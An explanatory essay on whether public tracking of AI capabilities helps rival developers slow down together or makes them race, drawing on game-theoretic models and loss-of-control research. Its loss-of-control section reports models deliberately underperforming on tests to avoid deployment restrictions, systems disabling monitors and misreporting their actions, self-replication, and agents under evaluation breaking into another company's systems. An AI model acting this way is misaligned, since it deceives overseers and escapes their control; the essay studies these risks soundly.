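# Public information about AI capability progress and coordination on controlling advanced AI

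## What is published about AI progress, and what there is to coordinate

AI companies, independent evaluators and governments publish measurements of what AI systems can do, and some of the abilities they measure could let a system escape human control. Does this publicity help rival firms and states slow down together, or does it make them race harder?

The rival developers build frontier systems, which are the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Here, a developer races if it develops capabilities as fast as possible whatever the others do, and paces if it deliberately keeps development to a speed that safety work can match. Capability tracking is the repeated, published measurement of what these systems can do. People disagree about how it affects the choice between racing and pacing.

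### Loss of control

The governments that met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 started a regular review of the science, to which over 100 experts now contribute. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), uses "loss of control" for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It does not cover "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many decisions without any system resisting them.

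The active kind can happen only if a system has abilities that could undermine control, has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity. Capability tracking measures the abilities but provides much less information about propensity and deployment, so a rising score is evidence about only one of the three conditions.

A newer definition is less strict. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, assessed an incident from that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous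 system, keep it within limits or halt it. People did stop the breach, so it hardly counts as loss of control under the stricter definition, but it comes much closer under the panel's. Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it, a working definition that falls between the two.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists ten abilities that researchers have proposed could let an AI system escape human control, and reports no agreement on which combination would be enough. Several of them matter most for public tracking. The ability to work autonomously for long periods underlies the others, because a system would have to carry out plans with many steps and overcome obstacles. Skill at AI research matters because a system that can improve itself, or build better systems, can gain abilities it now lacks. A system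 could use offensive cyber skill to deter or block people who try to regain control. Self-replication means that a system copies its code and its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) to new machines, so shutting down one copy would not stop the others. Some of the steps in replication are mundane, such as passing the identity checks of a firm that rents out computing power.

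Evasion of oversight covers disabling monitors and giving false accounts of what a system has done. It can also make published test scores misleading. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe capability tests in which some models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, had concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

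### Who publishes what

A handful of organizations publish most of the public measurements of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has a widely shared chart on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new models. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs an index of general capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous skills. Developers issue system cards, which describe the testing of each new model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has added an index of how far AI has taken over the company's own research.

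| Publisher | Publication | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizons | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | General capability on a single scale, from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results | Whether models can carry out dangerous tasks, such as the steps of self-replication |
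| Developers | System cards | What a new model can do and what risks testers found |
| Anthropic | Index of automated research | The share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads |

To measure a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of two hours thus describes how hard a task the model can manage, though readers often mistake it for the time the model can run unattended. The model typically finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

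A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score near the top, which prevents comparisons across several years. To address this, Epoch AI combines its benchmarks. It uses the results of models tested on more than one benchmark to work out which benchmarks are harder, and gives more credit for doing well on those.

Developers control their own system cards, though outsiders contribute to them. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) tested the model over ten business days and considered whether using it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

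Much of the newest measurement concerns AI research itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on the abilities that could speed up this research, and its full title describes them as getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's staff then scored. In November 2026, OpenAI released figures on the share of research tasks that its agents complete on their own. According to a Russian-language account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also wants laboratories to track and disclose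 signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors.

### Four kinds of information

A published fact about AI progress may concern how near the danger is, who is ahead, whether a rival has slowed, or how systems are built. A competitor has reason to act quite differently depending on which of these it learns, but debates often treat "transparency" as a single quantity.

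Information about how close the danger is matters equally to everyone. If testers find that current models can complete most of the steps of self-replication, that gives both the leading laboratory and the one in fourth place reason to be careful.

Evidence that one laboratory is ahead is good news for that laboratory and bad news for its rivals. Epoch AI's index is well suited to comparing laboratories because it puts every model on one scale. METR's page is poorly suited to ranking them, because METR has limited capacity, skips some releases, and warns readers against treating its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models. The same chart of rising capabilities can alarm readers who notice how high the line has climbed and spur competition among those who notice which laboratory leads.

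A benchmark score on a given date cannot show whether a rival has slowed its work over time. A company might hold back a finished model while continuing development at full speed, or cut its research sharply and still lead the rankings for months because of earlier work. Better evidence would be internal information about how much computing power the company uses for research and for safety, and what its unreleased models can do. Some of this information would reveal nothing about danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, treats the monitoring of safety computing as a separate policy because it makes no finding public.

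Developers guard information about how they build their systems (training techniques, data, experimental design). This information helps rivals catch up, but it is mostly unnecessary for warning people.

A case from November 2026 shows how hard it is to release one kind of information without another. From August to October, METR worked at Anthropic, where it interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models at close to twice the earlier pace, though this estimate was very uncertain. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that confidential details might speed up other developers. The public received a finding about how near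 the danger was, but without the methods, and had to trust METR's judgement more than METR thought ideal.

Competitors could still learn from the published part that Anthropic was moving fast, which bears on who is ahead. They could also learn that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. That gives competitors a hint about where to spend money, though it doesn't tell them what methods to use.

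*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that someone who looked only at the public models in the report could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the same rate. That reading fails once the internal models are added to the chart. If outsiders can miss an acceleration this way, they can presumably miss a slowdown too.

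### What there is to coordinate

Coordination is worthwhile only if rivals acting separately would go faster than they would choose to go together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates this difference for the takeoff period, the stretch of rapid AI advance that it models. In its calibration, takeoff lasts 18 months when three laboratories race, and the probability of catastrophe is 75.0 percent. Under a common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 4.1 percent.

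Two forces open this gap. A laboratory that speeds up endangers everyone but weighs only the harm to itself, and it fears that a faster rival will take the prize. Under a common rule, the laboratories weigh the harm to everyone and arrive together, so the prize is as large as before and nobody loses it by waiting. In the model, the contest for the prize is the stronger force. Removing it first closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk, whereas requiring every laboratory to devote a 25 percent share to safety while the race continues only lowers the risk to 53.6 percent. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, and they would change with the assumptions. The strength of the contest comes from an assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and no strength yields that share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

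In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio complained that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks and then say they are locked in a race to make their systems more powerful. Whether they could leave the race depends on which of two situations they are in.

Suppose two laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can race or hold back. Each would most like to race while the other holds back, and would least like to hold back while the other races. Both would rather hold back together than race together. But racing is better for each laboratory whatever its rival does, because it wins the prize if the rival holds back and avoids being left behind if the rival races. Both therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Assurances don't help, because a laboratory that is certain its rival has slowed can get its best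 outcome by racing. Only a change in the rewards, through a penalty or an enforceable agreement, can alter the result.

In an assurance game, each laboratory prefers joint pacing to any other outcome, but it will race if it expects the other to race, because it does not want to pace alone. Joint pacing and joint racing can therefore both be stable, and which one occurs depends on what each laboratory expects the other to do. Credible news that one laboratory has slowed down gives the other a reason to do the same.

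A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game differ here only in whether a laboratory would rather race while its rivals slow down or slow down along with them. A laboratory that expects winning to leave it rich and safe will prefer to race alone. One that expects a win at full speed to end in loss of control, for itself and everyone else, will prefer that all of them slow down. Evidence about how near the danger is can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, provided that the laboratories believe it. Evidence about whether a rival has slowed can then help them slow down together.

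Real competition also lasts for years, so rivals can react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models developers who observe each other's progress only after a lag. However short the lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that no developer gains by changing course alone. A joint slowdown can also be an equilibrium, because a developer that secretly speeds up risks setting off a race when the others find out. If the capabilities of models still in the laboratory are public, the others find out sooner, so cheating is less attractive and the slowdown can hold under a wider range of conditions.

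It is also not quite enough for each side to know the facts. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet at a café in the evening, and each walks past alone that morning and sees a notice that it will close early. Neither knows that the other has seen the notice, so each may still go in case the other is waiting there. If they had read it together, they would have made other plans on the spot. The closure would then have been common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

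When a test result is public, each laboratory can see it and know that its rivals can too. A confidential warning doesn't give them this shared knowledge. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers and researchers report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government, which would alert those able to respond before the public heard of them. This would give defenders more time to prepare, but a laboratory wouldn't learn what its rivals had seen by filing a report. Even when information is public, people can disagree about what it means. Experts with access to the same research on loss of control still range from those who think it implausible to those who think it could end in human extinction.

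Supporters of shared tracking believe that open evidence of danger lets rivals slow down together, because each can see the danger and see that the others know about it. Critics reply that the same evidence shows who is ahead, which pushes those behind to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this pattern in a short, stylised contest. Others think the evidence will come too late, because firms' investments will rule out a slowdown before anyone can agree on one. Some say voluntary pledges also get in the way, because they take the place of binding limits. Those who put verification first argue that no agreement will last unless rivals can see each other slow down. Sceptics of the measurements doubt that the published figures are accurate enough, or early enough, to support an agreement.

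## The case that shared tracking lets rivals slow down together

Many people at the leading AI companies say they would rather go slower but can't do it alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. If such statements are sincere, the companies are in an assurance game, and doubt about whether the others would slow down keeps each from doing so.

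In *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) distinguish altruistic cooperation, in which one party gives something up to help another, from mutualistic cooperation, in which everyone who takes part gains. Slowing down together in an assurance game is mutualistic because each company does it for its own benefit, so a company in that position does not have to become more generous.

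### A worked example

Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows one laboratory's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

These payoffs describe an assurance game. A laboratory that slows alone gets nothing, since it loses the race and still lives with the danger.

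Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing yields 4*p* on average. Racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Slowing is better only if *p* is above 2/3, so a laboratory that thinks its rival will probably slow may still have good reason to race.

Now suppose that the danger is real and that each laboratory has a 0.6 probability of discovering this through its own private tests, independently of the other. A laboratory that does not discover the danger races. For one that does, the best case is that its rival slows whenever the rival has also discovered the danger, which has probability 0.6. Even then, the expected payoff is 2.4 from slowing and 2.6 from racing, so the laboratory races. The same is true for its rival. There is therefore a 0.36 probability that both laboratories know the danger is real and would rather slow down together, but both race.

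If an evaluator publishes the finding, each laboratory knows that the other has seen it, so the probability rises from 0.6 to 1. A laboratory that expects its rival to act on the finding gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so mutual slowing is now an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one too, because a laboratory that expects its rival to ignore the finding gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Publication therefore makes a joint slowdown possible but isn't enough to bring one about.

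The example does not require perfect common knowledge. If the private tests had succeeded with probability 0.7, an informed laboratory could have slowed down without any publication. Game theorists call this weaker condition common *p*-belief. *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making, explains that a fact is common *p*-belief when everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on. When *p* is close to 1, people can coordinate almost as well as with common knowledge.

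The payoffs can matter more than any of this. If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whether the rival slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The laboratories are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and no information about what the rival knows or intends will help. But if the lone racer still gets 3 and the lone slower gets 1 instead of 0, perhaps because its safety research also protects its rival, slowing is better once *p* passes 1/2, and the private tests would have been enough.

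### Which game the laboratories are in

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, shows when one game becomes the other. In its model, two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A* and the second gets *B*. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophic risk.

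When *A* is larger than *B*, a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than *c*, they are in an assurance game, where joint restraint and joint acceleration are both stable. With a first prize of 10, a second prize of 2 and *x* at 0.25, accelerating alone gains 2, so any *c* above 2 produces an assurance game. But however large *c* is, a country won't hold back alone, because once its rival has accelerated it bears *c* either way, and accelerating too raises its chance of winning back to 0.5.

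When evidence of danger is public, each side raises its own estimate of *c* and can infer that the other has probably done the same. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) gave the gloomier reading, that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and reported that American laboratories and policymakers feared slowing down alone would give China the lead. That fear is real, but it doesn't show which game they are in, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of those who favour racing, and rejects it because racing raises several risks, its benefits may be overestimated, and it makes opponents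 more likely to race.

In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the economist Roger Myerson considers players who face a prisoner's dilemma and then an assurance game. Each can be friendly until someone is aggressive, and aggressive from then on. With his payoffs, a player who is aggressive in the first game gains 2 there but loses 3 in the second, so both are friendly from the start. Laboratories that would profit from racing today, but expect to need one another's restraint when systems become more dangerous, might hold back for the same reason. This would work only if each could see what the others had done.

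### Why a public announcement is different

Experiments suggest that people grasp the difference between knowing something and knowing that others know it. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), participants decided whether to attempt a risky joint venture that depended on a partner doing the same. One partner played a butcher who could make hot dogs, and the other played a baker who could make the buns. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports that only about 10 percent of those with private knowledge of the day's price took the risk. Just under half did when a messenger had told both partners the price, and the share was higher still when a loudspeaker had announced it to everyone.

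A loudspeaker works better than messengers because no finite chain of messages creates common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (2026) proposes that when an event is conspicuous and public, people assume that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, without working through each step. A widely reported test result might be such an event for AI companies.

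However, the butcher and the baker were not competitors, and nobody doubted what the price of a hot dog meant. Their behaviour supports the mechanism but does not show that rival companies would respond to a capability score the same way.

### A point at which to act

Even if both laboratories know the danger and know that they both know, they still have two equilibria to choose from. Players tend to choose the better one, but *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, an experimental study of coordination, argues that this describes their behavior without explaining it. Each laboratory would slow down if it expected the other to, but what the other does depends in turn on what it expects from the first.

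The economist Thomas Schelling looked for what settles such expectations. He asked his students where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement. Many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, Schelling called such an answer a focal point. People converge on it because each expects the others to expect it. It has to stand out, and it helps if it is unique, but it doesn't have to be fair or convenient. When he gave people a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

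Focal points still influence people whose interests conflict. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two people must divide $16 and will lose it all if their written claims total more than that. A mediator suggests $11 for one and $5 for the other, then leaves. All 15 people Schelling tested wrote down the mediator's figures. He thought that fact-finding reports in real negotiations may work similarly, by supplying a specific suggestion where there was none, and that the facts in them matter less.

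If he was right, publishing a chart of rising capabilities is not enough for rivals to slow down together, because the chart contains no suggestion about when to stop. A published threshold can contain one if it specifies both a test result and what developers should do when a model reaches it. *Coordinated Pausing*, for example, proposes that developers halt certain work whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. With such a threshold, each laboratory knows when its rivals will expect it to act, even if they have signed no agreement.

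Some thresholds would hold better than others. Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree invites another small step. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas. Everyone could understand "no gas", whereas a rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling marvelled that no one had exploded a nuclear weapon in war for six decades. He pointed out that by about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional ones, yet people still treated all nuclear weapons as a separate class.

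By that standard, an AI system's ability to copy itself to new machines without human help is a better line than a time horizon of 40 hours. Nobody could say why the limit should be 40 hours and not 45, and a developer whose model had reached 41 could claim to have hardly crossed it. Round numbers attract agreement, as Schelling noticed in ordinary haggling, so a numerical threshold could still work, but it would be easier to shift.

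Too much information can also obscure a focal point. Schelling told people with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax of $25 between them without conferring, and most split it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most chose equal shares instead. A dozen competing indices of AI progress might similarly obscure a threshold that would have stood out alone. Schelling also observed that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately confuse matters by finding multiple definitions for every term, and a company that would rather race could do the same.

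### What outsiders can do with the information

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for informing people outside the laboratories as well. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (later METR), which was deciding how much of its work to publish. He had in mind test results, the tasks and methods behind them, descriptions of what AI agents did well or badly, and even small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from the results.

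Christiano argued that people who underestimate AI systems take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes that its system can't tell a test from real use. He thought governments would respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities unless a dramatic accident came first. Clearer evidence would also make reckless policies harder to defend credibly.

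He conceded that the same information may raise investment, since investors who have underestimated AI will put in more money once they correct their view. Researchers may also make faster progress once they understand a system's limits. He still made what he called a wild guess that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from this acceleration. He thought the people keenest to build AI quickly were already pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. They also knew the systems well, so published results would teach them less than they would teach outsiders. He thought policy, by contrast, was more sensitive to "consensus and clarity".

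Part of the argument is that faster progress now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later. Christiano guessed that speeding up progress by a day through better AI agents would slow it by half a day later, though he allowed that the figure could be anywhere from nothing to nine-tenths of a day. He also guessed that a day would be worth about twice as much for safety once systems were very powerful, so on his figures the later gain would exactly offset the earlier loss. This part of the argument has aged less well than the rest because it assumed that companies were neglecting agents, which they no longer are. The claim that outsiders learn most from publication doesn't depend on that assumption.

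Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, extended the case to systems that companies have not released. He argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A few insiders would judge whether the system was under control, and scientists elsewhere could neither check their reasoning nor help. Secrecy would also leave a small group with enormous power and nobody able to object. Kokotajlo had once worried that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up, but he came to think that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that a foreign government would probably learn of the milestones even if the public did not.

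His answer to that worry also makes joint pacing harder to defend. If rivals race at full speed whatever they learn, disclosure can't slow them down any more than it can speed them up. The case for joint pacing fits better with rivals who race because they expect everyone else to.

Outsiders can also change the payoffs. In the version of the example where a lone racer gets 5, information shared among the laboratories is useless. But a government alarmed by a published finding could impose a penalty of 1.5 on any laboratory that races. A lone racer would then get 3.5 and two racers would get 0.5 each, so slowing would be the better choice if the rival were more likely than not to slow. With a penalty above 2, slowing would be better whatever the rival did. Public evidence can therefore matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, if it leads someone with the power to penalize racing to do so. Employees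 may also apply pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

### Whether coordination is as hard as people suppose

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that slowing down requires anything like a world government. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she pointed out that nearly everyone avoids eating sand, without a treaty or inspectors, because they know it would be bad for them. If advanced AI is bad enough for whoever builds it, spreading good information might be most of what is needed to slow it down. Where the danger is less extreme, social disapproval or similar laws in different countries might be enough.

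Grace also made a small game to show that danger changes the logic of a race. Each of two players can build or hold back. A player who builds loses 1, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. This is an ordinary arms race, in which each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then added a 50 percent chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. If the other player holds back, building now yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0. If the other player builds, building yields −6 on average and holding back yields −10. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

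With her payoffs, each player should build whatever the other does if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each should copy the other, and above 90 percent neither should ever build. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and the lower threshold is very sensitive to them. If each player lost 100 from destruction instead of 10, copying would become the best policy at about 8 percent. That is within the 5 to 10 percent range she gave for the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity.

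In a more elaborate model, Grace found a case where a player should put everything into safety even though its rival is racing and unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. In that case, half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, and the player gains more from making the rival safer than from a chance of winning. The result depends on the model's particular settings, and Grace concluded only that nobody should take the arms race for granted.

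Writing in Time in 2023, she compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but one thinks of sprinting because a neighbour might. She added that most people have little reason to care which company wins, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal. The public could therefore be in an assurance game while the people who make the decisions are in a prisoner's dilemma, which is another reason to give outsiders the evidence.

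Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and all say that AI poses a huge risk. In her latest essay on the subject, *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what exactly would stop them from agreeing to pause together, or from calling the leader of China. She poses this as a challenge and doesn't prove that they would succeed. She also assumes they could work out how to check on one another.

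Four executives in a room could create common knowledge among themselves without publishing anything, which raises the question of why tracking needs to be public. Publication matters more for those outside the room, such as smaller developers, foreign laboratories, employees and legislators, any of whom could undo the agreement or help enforce it.

### Agreeing on measurements without agreeing on danger

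Two laboratories can accept the same test result and draw opposite conclusions from it. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities or whether it poses severe risks. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their model, which assumes that both countries judge the risks and benefits alike, though real countries may not.

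Supporters can reply that coordination needs less agreement than this objection implies. In Grace's game, one player may put the chance of destruction at 50 percent and another at 85 percent, but each should copy the other, so both can hold back together. They also do not need to share reasons. An army may have refrained from using gas out of principle or fear of retaliation, and the limit worked in either case. People who doubt the danger can also say in advance which result would change their minds. Fist and Khan themselves favour some preparatory policy despite their uncertainty.

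These replies fail for a laboratory that looks at the evidence and concludes that the danger is small. It would still rather race alone, and its rivals, knowing this, will race too. In the worked example, suppose a published finding reaches every laboratory but persuades each with probability only 0.6. The chance that a rival slows is then no higher than when the tests were private, and everyone races as before. For the laboratories to slow down together, the finding must persuade each of them, and each must be able to tell that it has persuaded the others.

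A public statement of concern helps a little with that. But a laboratory that secretly intends to race also has a reason to sound worried, because it gets 3 if its rival slows and 2 if its rival doesn't.

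## The case that knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous

Critics of open tracking worry that a laboratory will skip safety work to get ahead if it learns that it is nearly level with a rival. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. They concluded, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous as competitors learn more about capabilities, including their own.

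### How the race works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

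A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some ceiling, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by giving up safety, so the higher the ceiling, the more capability matters relative to safety sacrifices. When the ceiling is low, a team that gives up safety can beat a much more capable one.

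Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows them all. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

### One race with three amounts of information

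In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 3. Losing and disaster are both worth 0, so each team wants to maximize its safety level multiplied by its chance of winning.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both face the same problem and choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. Suppose both start at full safety and one lowers its safety by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/3, because the difference between the two capabilities has a probability density of 1/3 at zero. A win is worth 1, so the team gains *d*/3. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk *d* of disaster, so it loses *d*/2. The loss exceeds the gain, so neither team cuts safety and the risk of disaster is 0.

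When each team knows its own capability, weak teams start to take risks with safety. Suppose a team with capability *x*, below 2, expects its rival to set safety at half the rival's capability. The rival's score is then also half its capability, so if the team chooses safety *s*, it wins when the rival's capability is below 2(*x* − *s*), which has probability 2(*x* − *s*)/3. The product of this probability and *s* is largest when *s* is *x*/2, so the team does best by following the same rule as its rival. A team with capability of 2 or more chooses full safety.

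The more capable team always wins under this rule, so a disaster can happen only if both teams have capability below 2. The probability of that is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In those cases the winner's capability averages 4/3, its safety 2/3 and its risk 1/3. The overall risk is 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the laggard would give up almost all its safety if that let it win, because it gets nothing from losing. With no safety at all, the laggard's score equals its capability. The leader can be sure of staying in front only if its own safety is no higher than its lead, so it sets its safety equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is only 0.2 ahead therefore has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

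Small leads are more likely than large ones, and a lead of *L* has a probability density of 2(3 − *L*)/9. The risk is 1 − *L* when the lead is below 1, and zero when it is larger. The average risk is the integral of (1 − *L*) × 2(3 − *L*)/9 from 0 to 1, which is 8/27, or about 30 percent.

*Racing to the Precipice* also gives formulas for races with more teams. With five teams and the same enmity and ceiling, the risk is much higher and depends less on what the teams know.

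| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every capability | 30% | 54% |

If the ceiling on capability is high enough and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because a weak team is less likely to win.

### Why near-ties do the damage

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take large risks if they are nearly equal. As the maximum possible capability rises, races between two weak teams become rare more quickly than races between nearly equal teams. With a maximum of 10, the risk of disaster is 1.3 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 9.7 percent when each also knows its rival's.

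When enmity is lower, making capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own. With enmity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, the risk is 42 percent when everything is public and 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability. A laggard that benefits from its rival's success is less willing to endanger it, so the leader can take more precautions. The safest case is still the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and the risk in this example is then zero.

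Armstrong and colleagues called the harm from knowledge an information hazard. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) had defined this as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type he lists, the "unveiling hazard", fits the race well. For example, people buy insurance because they don't know who will be unlucky. If everyone found out, the lucky would leave the scheme and it would collapse.

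In *Racing to the Precipice*, the two teams have an even chance of winning before they learn their capabilities. With enmity of 1, each team's expected payoff is therefore half the winner's average safety. That is 0.50 if nobody will learn anything, 0.43 if each will learn its own capability and 0.35 if everything will become public, so both teams would prefer that nobody learn anything. A team that later discovers it is far ahead may change its mind, because it has no reason to hurry if its rival has no hope of catching up.

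Bostrom also lists an "idea hazard", in which showing that something is possible can help others do it. A published AI result might have that effect, but the race model excludes this effect because it treats capabilities as fixed. Anthropic made copying harder when it removed technical details from METR's findings, but that kind of redaction gives no protection against a near-tie, where the harm comes from knowing the ranking.

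### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They consider two states that are developing a dangerous military technology, and keep the earlier rules for capability, safety and enmity. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

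exp(*m* *k*₁) / [exp(*m* *k*₁) + exp(*m* *k*₂)].

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. When *m* is 0, each side wins half the time whatever the scores. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time when *m* is 6, and 88 percent when it is 20. In the limit of infinite *m*, the side with the higher score always wins, which is the model Armstrong and colleagues studied.

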